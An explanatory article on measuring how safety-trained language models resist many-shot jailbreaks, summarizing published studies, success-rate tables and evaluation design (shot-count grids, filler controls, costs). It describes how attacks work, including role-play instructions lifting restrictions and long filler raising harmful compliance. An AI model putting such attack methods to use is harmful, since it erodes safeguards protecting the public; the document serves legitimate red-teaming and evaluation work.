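# Evaluating how well safety-trained language models resist long-context adversarial prompts

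## Many-shot attacks and why refusal tests on short prompts miss them

A many-shot attack is a way to get a safety-trained language model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The attacker writes a very long prompt containing tens to thousands of examples of a model complying with harmful requests, then adds a new harmful request at the end. Some models that refuse the request on its own will answer it when it follows these examples. The common safety test sends a model one short request at a time and counts the refusals, so it misses this weakness. To measure it, evaluators have to vary the text before the request as well as the request itself.

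### Safety training, context windows and in-context learning

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and then train it further to act as an assistant. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or another model prefer. Both methods shift probabilities so that a refusal becomes much more likely than a compliant answer after a harmful request, but neither writes a fixed rule into the model. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past this training.

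A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can take in at once. Anthropic's plain-language account *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the usual window was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models accepted a million tokens or more, enough for several long novels.

Long context windows are useful partly because of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. A user who wants customer complaints sorted into categories can paste in some that are already sorted, and the model will sort the rest the same way without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Each example is called a shot, or demonstration. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) used longer windows to supply hundreds or thousands of shots, where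 earlier work had supplied a few, and found significant gains in performance.

A many-shot attack exploits a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Each example, or shot, is an invented exchange in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant complies. The attacker sends the whole dialogue as a single prompt ending with the target request, and the evaluator scores the model's answer to that request. Researchers had already studied short versions in 2023, but Anthropic notes that a model shown only a handful of invented exchanges is still likely to refuse.

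### The 2024 study

*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, was the first large study of attacks that put hundreds of examples in the prompt instead of a handful. They tested five models: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. Most of the experiments used only Claude 2.0.

The team used three kinds of task. The first was a set of plainly harmful requests in four categories, derived from the usage policies of large AI companies. The second was a personality test made up of yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy or narcissism, where the harmful answer is the one that displays the trait. For the third, the team took 568 innocent questions on topics such as cooking or guitars and counted how often the model insulted the person asking.

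On the harmful requests, Claude 2.0 gave these percentages of harmful answers, to the nearest whole number:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

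Up to 8 shots, the model complies with about 1% or less of the requests in every category. The rate then climbs, sooner for deception than for violent or hateful content, and reaches roughly 40% to 75% at 205 shots. The small differences in the first rows mean little, since with a few hundred questions per category 1% is only a few answers. The longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and Anil and colleagues saw no plateau by that point.

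The paper's summary is that the attack does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. This slightly simplifies the data, because the number of shots needed depends heavily on the target request. For insults, the success rate passed 50% at around 8 shots and 90% by 256, but for violent or hateful requests the attack still failed more often than not at 205.

The team compared all five models only on the personality test. On that test, about 128 shots were enough to make every model adopt the harmful behaviour at rates close to 100%. Llama 2 could take in only 4,096 tokens, which limited how many shots it could receive. The team left out Google's models because they did not expose the probabilities needed for part of the analysis.

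The token counts also explain why the attack needed longer context windows. About 70,000 tokens for a little more than 200 shots is roughly 300 tokens per shot. A 4,000-token window would have held about a dozen shots, and with that many, Claude 2.0 still refused nearly all of the harmful requests.

A second group within the same team repeated the test with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Claude 2.0 complied with none of the 200 requests when asked directly. The 128-shot attack succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the most successful earlier attack that HarmBench's makers had tried on the model.

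These numbers are out of date, since newer models have long since replaced all five. Anthropic also briefed other developers and added mitigations to its own systems before publishing. The basic attack required access through an API, the interface that programmers use, because consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented dialogue. The 73% figure is therefore not a measure of the risk from a current chatbot, though the overall pattern of the results has held up better than the specific rates.

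### A refusal rate is one point on a curve

An evaluator in 2023 who put the same four sets of requests to Claude 2.0 with zero, one or eight shots would have reported each time that it refused about 99% or more of harmful requests. Each report would have been accurate, but none would have shown what happened at 64 shots. Attack success rate, the share of target requests for which the judge finds that the attack obtained a harmful answer, depends on shot count, and a plot of this relationship is called a success curve. The ordinary refusal test measures only the low-shot end of the curve.

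A zero-shot test would rank two models as equal even though one could keep its rate of harmful answers near zero through a thousand shots while the other began answering harmfully at fifty. Improvement at zero shots also doesn't guarantee improvement at higher shot counts. Anil and colleagues fitted a power law to the probability of harmful answers and found that further safety training mostly raised the number of shots the attack needed.

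Later work on newer models suggests that attack success doesn't always rise with the number of demonstrations, which supports measuring the whole curve. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and found ranges where adding demonstrations lowered attack success. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of models acting as agents on long tasks, reports that refusal rates shift unpredictably as the context grows, with marked increases for some models. An evaluator who measures only at zero and 256 shots may therefore miss a peak or a dip in between.

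Long contexts can also weaken refusal without demonstrations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) replaced the invented dialogue with a real one, in which a simulated user kept pressing after the first refusal. Nearly all answers were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% were safe by a depth of 11. The study does not attribute the drop to accumulated context alone, because the user's messages also changed during the conversation. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, and found that long inputs exposed weaknesses that existing benchmarks had not shown.

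Length by itself, however, does not undo safety training in most models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that most models still refuse a harmful request in a long context when the request is explicit, but that refusals drop sharply when the models have to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. A high success rate for many-shot attacks therefore does not show that long prompts in general defeat refusals. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) also cautions that, although many-shot attacks are widely studied, results on them do not cover attacks that work through tool use or gradual shifts of intent.

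### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who look for vulnerabilities and can adapt their inputs to the system they are testing. In red teaming, a single harmful answer counts as a result because it proves that the model can produce one, but it doesn't show whether the model would do so once in two attempts or once in ten thousand. A benchmark estimates how often each model fails by giving every model the same requests under fixed conditions. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) included this distinction among the eight lessons they drew from their work at Microsoft in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*: "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking".

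In practice, red teaming and benchmarking have become mixed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming used to yield qualitative findings about a system's weaknesses, and that testers increasingly use it to produce attack success rates. Many-shot evaluation is an example, because the percentages in the 2024 study are benchmark figures for an attack that a red-teamer discovered.

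*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful answers. If a model refuses all 520 harmful prompts in a set the size of the public AdvBench, the result favours a true harmful-answer rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, which is strong evidence. But the same result favours a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. At rates that low, a single harmful answer would provide more information than 520 refusals.

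Kaur adds that the rate measured in an evaluation can change while the model stays the same, because it also depends on how answers are elicited, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling. Five hundred refusals at zero shots are good evidence of how a model behaves at zero shots, but the Claude 2.0 figures show that they can be poor evidence of how it behaves at a hundred.

### The parts of a many-shot evaluation

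NIST, the US standards institute, released draft guidance on benchmark evaluations in January 2026. Its notice about the guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides an evaluation into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A many-shot evaluation follows the same order but requires some additional decisions.

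To build a many-shot test, the evaluator first needs a stock of demonstrations and a set of target requests, and has to decide how closely the two should resemble each other in topic and format. The evaluator then chooses the shot counts. The 2024 study mostly doubled them, from 1 to 128, and finished at 205. Jumping from 8 to 205 would have revealed the weakness but not the shot count at which it began.

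A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then decides whether each answer counts as harmful. Evaluators summarize these decisions as a number, such as the attack success rate at a given shot count or a measure of how quickly the curve climbs.

That number needs an uncertainty estimate, since different questions, demonstrations or sampled answers would have changed it. Anil and colleagues gave no error bars, arguing that a trend repeated across several datasets was worth more than precision on one. That argument is reasonable for showing that an effect exists, but weaker for judging whether one model resists better than another, when the gap may be a few percentage points. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates would be invalid even without sampling error, because the two rates measure different things.

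## Building the test prompts and choosing shot counts

A many-shot prompt has more parts that can vary than an ordinary refusal test, which makes results from two teams harder to compare. Besides the target request, these parts include the demonstrations, their order and layout, any instruction at the top, and the shot count. An evaluator has to hold each part fixed or vary it on purpose, and record which parts were fixed and which varied.

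### Choosing the target requests

A target request belongs in the test only if answering it would clearly be a failure. Many requests that look harmful don't qualify. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) give the example of writing encryption functions, which security software needs as much as ransomware does. They found such dual-intent requests throughout earlier test sets and filtered their own several times to remove or rewrite them. Any left in a test set will produce answers that count as successful attacks at every shot count, even though the demonstrations didn't cause them.

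Outside experts can help with this filtering. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models on 360 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Two specialists rated each request in the more technical half on whether it made scientific sense, whether it went beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing what it asked for. They disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate industrial work can involve the same procedures.

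The team also asked four of the tested models to label every request as harmful or harmless. The models labeled the request harmful in all but one of 1,440 cases, with blocked queries counted as harmful. This check takes little effort and guards against mistaking poor classification for weak resistance, since a model that doesn't classify a request as harmful may answer it without any attack.

Next, the evaluator needs to know which requests the models refuse at zero shots. Kim and colleagues sent their candidate requests to Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o without demonstrations, dropped every request that got an answer, and kept 50. A model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten responses passed their judges. By that rule, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests with no attack,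 Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

The alternative is to keep requests that some models answer even without an attack, and subtract that baseline rate from the rate under attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran 264 requests against eight open-weight models, both in plain form and rewritten with known single-prompt attacks. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the rewritten ones. The attacks therefore raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, less than half of what the second figure alone would suggest.

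Filtering out requests that any model answers at zero shots gives a success curve that starts near zero, which makes the effect of the demonstrations easy to see. However, it also hides differences between models, since it removes requests that some models refuse and others answer. Filtering separately for each model is worse, because the models are then tested on different requests. A reasonable compromise is to draw the curves from the requests that every model refuses, and to report separately how many each model answered at zero shots.

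The requests should also cover several types of harm. In the 2024 study, Claude 2.0's rate at 205 shots was nearly twice as high for deception as for violent or hateful requests, so an overall rate would depend heavily on the mix of categories. Anil and colleagues generated about 2,500 questions for each of their four categories, removed duplicates, and reviewed 200 per category by hand. Maple and colleagues used 24 requests for each of 11 hazards. Using equal numbers prevents one large category from dominating the average, but evaluators should still report the rate for each category. The number of requests needed depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect.

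### What HarmBench supplies

Many evaluators start from a public set of requests instead of writing their own. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. The 400 text behaviours are 200 "standard" standalone requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material, and 100 "contextual" requests that come with a supporting passage. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of the 510 for developing methods and reserved the other 410 for testing, with a rule against tuning attacks or defences on them.

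Standard requests are the easiest to place after a list of demonstrations, but they may not be the most consequential. In a small check, one member of the HarmBench team used Google to try to fulfil 20 randomly chosen requests from each of several sets. This worked for 50% of the sampled requests from AdvBench, an older public set, and for none of those from HarmBench's contextual set. A model that answers a contextual request is therefore more likely to give help that is hard to find elsewhere. Contextual requests include supporting passages that lengthen the prompt, so an evaluator should plot them separately.

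The 2024 replication, in which the 128-shot attack succeeded on 31% of the standard requests, also shows the risk of taking both targets and demonstrations from one public set. The replicating group built its demonstrations from harmful answers already in HarmBench's released data, so the targets and demonstrations came from the same 200 behaviours. Categories with few behaviours seldom appeared in the randomly drawn demonstrations, and these categories had the lowest success rates. Anil and colleagues warn against reading the low rates as robustness, since the model had seen few relevant examples.

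The group also tried drawing every demonstration from the target's own category. The attack succeeded more often, mainly at lower shot counts. But the categories were too small to fill a long prompt, so the group had to repeat requests, and the comparison varied repetition as well as topic. A separate, larger stock of demonstrations avoids both problems. The evaluator should also remove the target request and its close paraphrases from that stock, because otherwise the model could copy an answer already in the prompt.

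### What to fix and what to randomise in the demonstrations

The topic of the demonstrations can decide whether an attack appears to work. Anil and colleagues kept deception as the target category and found that the attack failed when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category. When the demonstrations came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as it had with deception examples. When the researchers repeated this second test with each of the four categories as the target, success fell for most of them, though it still rose steadily with more shots.

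On Llama and Qwen models, however, Kim and colleagues found that demonstrations on mixed topics had no consistent advantage over demonstrations on a single topic. They suggest that the source of the demonstrations may explain the difference. They took theirs from existing public datasets, while the 2024 team generated new ones with a model that had not been through harmlessness training. The two studies also used different models and requests, so the cause remains uncertain. This disagreement gives evaluators a reason to record where their demonstrations came from and to fix the share drawn from each category. A low attack success rate with narrow demonstrations could reflect the choice of topic more than the model's resistance.

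To test the effect of formatting, Anil and colleagues changed the speaker labels in the invented dialogue and measured the probability of an insulting answer. The new labels substantially moved the intercept, the model's starting resistance, but barely changed the slope, the rate at which added shots reduce that resistance. Two teams that use different labels could therefore agree on the slope and still report different success rates at 64 shots. Kim and colleagues found that changing the instruction at the top of the prompt altered both the height and the shape of the curve. An evaluator should use one format and one instruction for every model, and treat any alternative as a separate condition with its own curve.

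The order and selection of examples are better randomised than fixed, since no single order or set is the natural one. For ordinary in-context learning, *Order Matters* (2025) measures order sensitivity by shuffling a fixed set of examples, and selection sensitivity by swapping in different examples while keeping the ordering rule the same. An evaluator who reshuffles one set five times has measured only order sensitivity, so the error bars may look small even though another set of examples would have given a different curve.

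The order of examples can still matter when a prompt holds hundreds of them. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested five random orders of the same examples. On reasoning tasks, where each example includes worked steps, accuracy varied more between orders as the number of examples grew, although earlier research on tasks without reasoning had found that it varied less. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, found that advice on how many examples to use does not always carry over to other examples and orders. Even whether one example worked better than none depended heavily on which example they picked. These studies measured accuracy on harmless tasks, so the effect on refusals could be larger or smaller, but they give no reason to trust a many-shot curve built from one set of examples in one order.

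### Why published prompts can understate the risk

Providers can train their models to refuse a widely circulated jailbreak prompt or add a filter that recognises it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well for this reason, so they took general mechanisms from public sources and wrote new versions. An evaluator who pastes in a well-known prompt may be testing whether the provider has patched that particular text, and the underlying weakness could remain even if it has.

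The same problem affects the harmful requests themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safeguard filters, which are separate systems that screen a model's input or output, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy overall but scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. Overfitting to public prompts could explain the gap, as could contamination, meaning that those prompts were in the training data. But the new prompts also used professional framing that made the harm harder to spot, so some of the gap probably comes from their difficulty. A cleaner test would compare the public prompts with new ones written in the same style.

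The most widely used jailbreak benchmarks publish their prompts, as Maple and colleagues point out, but some others keep most of their material private for these reasons. *AILuminate* (2025), a general safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 24,000 prompts, split randomly and equally into a practice set and an official test set. MLCommons publishes 10% of the practice set to show outsiders what kind of prompt the benchmark contains, and supplies the rest of that set on request. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a model does much better on the old prompts than on the new ones, its developer has probably overfitted to the old ones.

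In jailbreak testing, a second reason to keep prompts private is that publishing working attacks would help attackers. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts, templates and code for both reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the test. To partly make up for this, the team publishes the scoring rules and error rates, and keeps the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Evaluators who run many-shot tests have more to withhold, since the demonstrations are themselves harmful text. Testing a closed model through an API also reveals every prompt to its provider, so an evaluator who plans to repeat the test needs a reserve of unused items.

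### A doubling grid of shot counts

Shot counts usually start at zero and then double (0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) up to 512, or as far as the context window allows. Doubling suits the attack because each added demonstration matters less than the one before, so adding four shots to 4 can change a model's behaviour noticeably, but adding four to 404 probably won't. Doubling covers the range from 0 to 512 with eleven points, whereas steps of eight would need 65 and still miss everything between 0 and 8.

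A test can miss successful attacks if its shot counts start too high or stop too low. For illegal or regulated goods, a 2024 test that stopped at 16 shots would have found almost no successful attacks. Kim and colleagues found that when the prompt opened with a malicious instruction, attack success in several models peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length of 128,000 tokens. At 200 tokens per demonstration, the early peak would come at about three to five shots, so a grid that began at 8 would miss it. Raising the shot count also makes the prompt longer, and separating those two effects takes additional controls.

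The evaluator then has to decide whether to draw new demonstrations for each shot count or nest them. If they are drawn fresh, the 64-shot and 128-shot prompts contain different examples, so some of the difference between their results is due to luck in the draw, and the curve becomes jagged. Nesting avoids this because the 128-shot prompt contains the same 64 examples plus 64 more, so the difference comes from the additions.

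Anil and colleagues nested their prompts. They started with a list as long as the largest shot count and made shorter prompts by cutting examples from the front, so the demonstrations closest to the target request stayed the same at every length. They note that this reduces the noise between points but adds some bias. If a list happens to contain unusually weak examples, the whole curve will be too low but still look smooth.

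Repeating the nested procedure with several independent lists removes most of that bias. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) uses a simple version for ordinary in-context learning: shuffle the whole stock, take the first *n* examples for each prompt size, and average over three shuffles. Each shuffle changes both the selection and the order. The stock needs to be much larger than the biggest prompt, though. If it holds exactly 512 demonstrations, every 512-shot prompt will contain the same examples in a different order, and results for the longest prompts will look more stable than they are.

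### What the grid costs

Input tokens account for most of the cost. For a single target request, one pass through the grid from 1 to 512 shots uses 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 demonstrations. If each demonstration takes 200 tokens, that is 204,600 tokens. With 100 requests and three independent draws, the total is about 61 million tokens for each model, not counting the requests, the answers or the judge.

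| Highest shot count | Tokens in the longest prompt | Tokens per pass, one request | 100 requests, three draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,800 | 25,400 | 7.6 million |
| 128 | 25,600 | 51,000 | 15.3 million |
| 256 | 51,200 | 102,200 | 30.7 million |
| 512 | 102,400 | 204,600 | 61.4 million |
| 1,024 | 204,800 | 409,400 | 122.8 million |

Doubling the highest shot count roughly doubles the total cost, because the added point costs about as much as all the earlier ones together. At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, the 512-shot grid would cost about $184 per model. That is affordable for one run, but sampling ten answers to every prompt could multiply it by ten. Longer demonstrations also raise the cost and may not fit in the context window. At 300 tokens each, 512 shots would need 153,600 tokens, too many for a 128,000-token window.

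Stopping at a low shot count is an easy way to save money, but it leaves out the part of the curve that the test is meant to measure. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, prompts averaged between about 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, depending on the model. The longest average was for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepts a million tokens, so the average prompt there filled about 0.5% of the context window. Results at that length are little guide to how a model will handle prompts of 70,000 tokens, the length at which the 2024 attack was still becoming more effective.

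Removing low shot counts saves very little, since those from 1 to 32 together use only about 6% of the tokens. It is better to keep every shot count and run fewer requests on the long prompts. An evaluator could run all 100 requests up to 64 shots, then only 40 of them at 128, 256 and 512, with three draws throughout. That takes about 29 million tokens, less than half of what running all 100 at every shot count would take. The evaluator should choose the 40 at random before seeing any results, balancing them across harm types. To see how the rate changes between 64 and 128 shots, the evaluator should compare the same 40 requests at both, since the other 60 may be easier or harder.

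A small pilot can show where to run the remaining tests. Running 20 requests once at 512 shots uses about 2 million tokens and will reveal a large weakness, though it can easily miss a small one. Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 attack variants in stages to reduce the number of tests. They tried each variant on 8 requests per subject area, dropped it for a given model and area if it succeeded on fewer than half, and ran the full 72 requests only for variants that also passed a second round with 24 new ones. For four models, the first round took 240,000 tests, compared with about 2.2 million for running everything. The method suits the team's goal of finding attacks that work at least 75% of the time. It would be a poor way to choose shot counts, because a model that refuses everything at 8 shots may still comply at 128.

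Some providers also charge less for text that repeats the opening of an earlier prompt. If all 100 requests follow the same list of demonstrations, the evaluator pays full price for that list only once. But three shared lists test only three selections of demonstrations, whereas three separate lists for each request would test 300.

When a model's probabilities are available, one long prompt can replace most of the grid. The model processes text from left to right, so a single pass over a 512-shot prompt gives the probability of the first answer with no examples before it, the second with one, and so on. Anil and colleagues used this method to measure negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives an answer. A pass takes about half as much compute as the doubling grid and covers every shot count. However, it only measures the probability of answers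 the evaluator has already written, so sampling is still needed to find out how often the model produces harmful answers of its own.

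## Separating the number of demonstrations from the length of the prompt

Every demonstration added to a many-shot prompt also makes the prompt longer. If each one takes 200 tokens, going from 64 to 512 shots adds 448 examples of compliance and about 90,000 tokens. If attack success rises between those two points, the model may have learned from the extra examples, its safety training may work less well in long prompts regardless of their content, or both. A plot of attack success against shot count can't separate these effects, because prompt length increases with shot count.

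Whether the demonstrations or the prompt's length weakens the model's refusals affects what else an evaluator should test. If the demonstrations weaken them, the risk is mostly confined to prompts containing an invented dialogue, which a filter could look for. If length weakens them, pasting in a long contract would also do so, and a test built only from harmful dialogues would miss most of the problem.

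### Designs that separate count from length

The most direct design gives every prompt the same length and varies how many demonstrations fill it. A 16,000-token prompt can hold 16 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens, 64 of 250 tokens, or about 256 of 62 tokens. All three prompts should produce the same attack success rate if only length matters, but the one with 256 demonstrations should produce the highest rate if the number of demonstrations matters.

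An evaluator can also fix the number of demonstrations and vary the length of each one. Sixty-four demonstrations of 62, 250 or 1,000 tokens make prompts of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. A weakness of both designs is that a 1,000-token answer also gives more detail than a 62-token answer and may come from a different dataset. Making the short answers by truncating the long ones keeps the topics constant but leaves some unnatural endings.

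Matched controls replace the demonstrations with other text of the same token length. Harmless questions and answers keep the dialogue format without the harmful content. One harmful demonstration repeated hundreds of times keeps both but removes the variety, while essays or meaningless filler remove the dialogue format and the harmful content. The rest of the prompt should contain no other attack, because it could cause a harmful answer that evaluators would wrongly attribute to the replacement text.

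A mixed prompt gives the cleanest comparison. Suppose a 32,000-token prompt has 128 slots of 250 tokens each. The evaluator puts harmful demonstrations in 0, 8, 32 or all 128 slots and harmless exchanges in the rest. Length, format and the total number of exchanges stay the same, so a change in attack success has to come from the proportion of harmful demonstrations. The evaluator should also randomise which slots hold the harmful demonstrations, since those nearest the target request may have more effect.

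A control prompt uses as many tokens as the prompt it matches. At 64,000 tokens per prompt, 100 requests with three draws each use about 19 million tokens per condition. Running the harmless control at only one or two long lengths, on the same random subset of requests as the attack, uses fewer tokens and still shows whether length alone has an effect.

### Kim and colleagues' test of count against length

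Kim and colleagues ran the largest set of these comparisons described here. Their main tests covered six open-weight models: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 with 3 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 72 billion. They left out most commercial models because built-in filters would have interfered, but added Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose filters they could switch off.

The experiments used the 50 target requests that remained after zero-shot filtering, so each request is worth two percentage points. The models ran at temperature 0, so they picked the most likely token at each step, and every experiment ran five times with the demonstrations reshuffled. GPT-4o judged the answers and labelled about 96% of a 500-answer sample correctly. Its instructions were to decide mainly whether the model had accepted or refused the request, so a useless answer that wasn't a refusal could count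 as a success.

To separate the number of demonstrations from the length of the prompt, the team built three sets of harmful demonstrations from public datasets. One held 128 long exchanges, one held 512 medium ones and one held 2,048 short ones, and each set filled about 128,000 tokens. The team also compared three opening instructions: a neutral request to be helpful, a role-play in which the model's usual restrictions did not apply, and a published jailbreak. They used the role-play in all later experiments because it showed the changes in attack success most clearly.

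The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B with the role-play instruction. Each row compares prompts of about the same length, with the shot count in brackets.

| Prompt length in tokens | Demonstrations of about 1,000 tokens | About 250 tokens | About 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% (1) | 34% (4) | 73% (16) |
| 2,000 | 61% (2) | 4% (8) | 62% (32) |
| 4,000 | 8% (4) | 0% (16) | 46% (64) |
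| 8,000 | 6% (8) | 2% (32) | 68% (128) |
| 16,000 | 2% (16) | 1% (64) | 54% (256) |
| 32,000 | 2% (32) | 4% (128) | 23% (512) |
| 64,000 | 3% (64) | 4% (256) | 31% (1,024) |
| 128,000 | 88% (128) | 85% (512) | 80% (2,048) |

With long demonstrations, attack success falls from 61% with one shot to 3% with 64, then rises to 88% with 128. An evaluator who stopped at 64 shots would have concluded that demonstrations make this model safer.

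The bottom row is the best evidence that length matters more than count. Its three prompts hold 128, 512 and 2,048 demonstrations, yet their success rates differ by at most eight percentage points. A prompt with 128 medium demonstrations, which take up only 32,000 tokens, succeeds 4% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor, and that the density of demonstrations affects only the point at which the success rate begins to fall.

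The middle of the table doesn't fit that conclusion well. At 16,000 tokens, success is 2% with long demonstrations, 1% with medium ones and 54% with short ones. A higher shot count doesn't explain the 54% either, because 64 short demonstrations already reach 46% in a prompt a quarter as long, while 64 medium ones reach 1%. The successful prompts all use short demonstrations, but it isn't clear why the length of a demonstration should matter. The team picked the exchanges in each stock for their length, so the short ones may also differ in topic or tone.

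Most of the models did not break at full length either. Only Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the late jump, with Qwen2.5-7B reaching 92%, 87% and 64% on the three stocks. Qwen2.5-14B stayed between 2% and 14%, and the other three models never exceeded 4% at that length. Gemini 1.5 Pro peaked at 46% with four shots and fell to 31% with 512. Anyone claiming that long prompts defeat safety training in general would have to explain why four of the six main models mostly resisted at 128,000 tokens.

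The early peak may also be unreliable, because its height seems to depend heavily on which example comes first. The 61% rate with one demonstration had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across the five runs. Since a single demonstration can't be reordered, this suggests that every run used the same example. In a separate experiment, the team repeated single harmful demonstrations and listed five different questions. The same model's one-shot rate there averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 31 points.

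### Harmless, repeated and meaningless filler

Using the same role-play instruction, Kim and colleagues then replaced the harmful demonstrations with other text. The harmless exchanges came from a public dataset of general questions, the continuous prose from essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, and the meaningless text from *Lorem ipsum*, the scrambled Latin that designers use as a placeholder. These are the attack success rates at about 128,000 tokens for the two models that had shown the late jump:

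| What filled the prompt | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful demonstrations | 85% | 87% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 68% | 50% |
| Varied harmless exchanges | 33% | 71% |
| One harmful demonstration, repeated | 79% | 4% |
| One harmless exchange, repeated | 85% | 8% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 76% | 10% |
| Essays | 15% | 68% |
| Meaningless continuous text | 95% | 18% |

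The results show that a prompt doesn't need harmful demonstrations to get harmful answers from these models. This matters to evaluators because a filter that searches for harmful examples would miss several of these prompts.

The content of the filler also matters. If only length mattered, each column would hold roughly the same number from top to bottom, but Llama-3.1-70B ranges from 15% to 95% and Qwen2.5-7B from 4% to 87%. The most damaging filler also differs between the models. Meaningless prose is the worst for Llama and one of the mildest for Qwen, while the reverse is true of essays. Testing one type of filler on one model would therefore give a misleading answer about the other.

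Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to respond more to the demonstrations themselves. At 512 shots, it gave a harmful answer 31% of the time when the demonstrations were varied and harmful, 3% when they were one harmless exchange repeated, and 1% when they were one harmful exchange repeated.

Some of the effects appear in prompts far too short for length to explain them. Llama-3.1-70B answered 3% of the requests with no demonstrations and 83% after a single harmless exchange of about 250 tokens. The role-play instruction may have already brought the model close to complying, so that one example of an assistant answering a question was enough to make it comply.

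The main gap in these controls is that the role-play instruction is itself an attack. The experiments therefore show that harmless text can help an attack succeed, but not that it can defeat refusals by itself. To test that stronger claim, an evaluator would put the same filler after a neutral instruction.

A sudden change at the end of the context window may also reflect a general decline in the model's performance. The team ran the Qwen models with YaRN, a method for extending the context length a model can handle, and language models often get worse at ordinary tasks near their length limit. Evaluators can check for this by asking simple, harmless questions after the same filler. If the model fails those too, the finding is as much about its long-context ability as its safety.

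### Why the 2024 curves rose smoothly

In Anil and colleagues' study, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers rose steadily up to nearly 70,000 tokens, whereas Llama-3.1-70B's rate mostly fell towards zero over that range when the demonstrations were medium or long. The two studies differ in their instructions, models, demonstrations and metrics, and the evidence on each of these differences is uneven.

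The added instruction accounts for most of the dip. Kim and colleagues ran the medium-length demonstrations under all three instructions, and Llama-3.1-70B responded as follows:

| Shots | Neutral instruction | Role-play instruction | Published jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 87% |
| 2 | 0% | 49% | 91% |
| 8 | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| 32 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 128 | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| 512 | 78% | 88% | 78% |

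With the neutral instruction, the rate of harmful answers has no early peak. With the published jailbreak, the model answers 87% of the requests when given no demonstrations, but only 2% when given 32. The simplest explanation is that the jailbreak caused the early failures and lost its influence as more text came between it and the target request. Anil and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they combined demonstrations with an optimised string of characters from another attack. The string greatly raised the probability of a harmful answer when there were no demonstrations, but had a much smaller effect in longer prompts.

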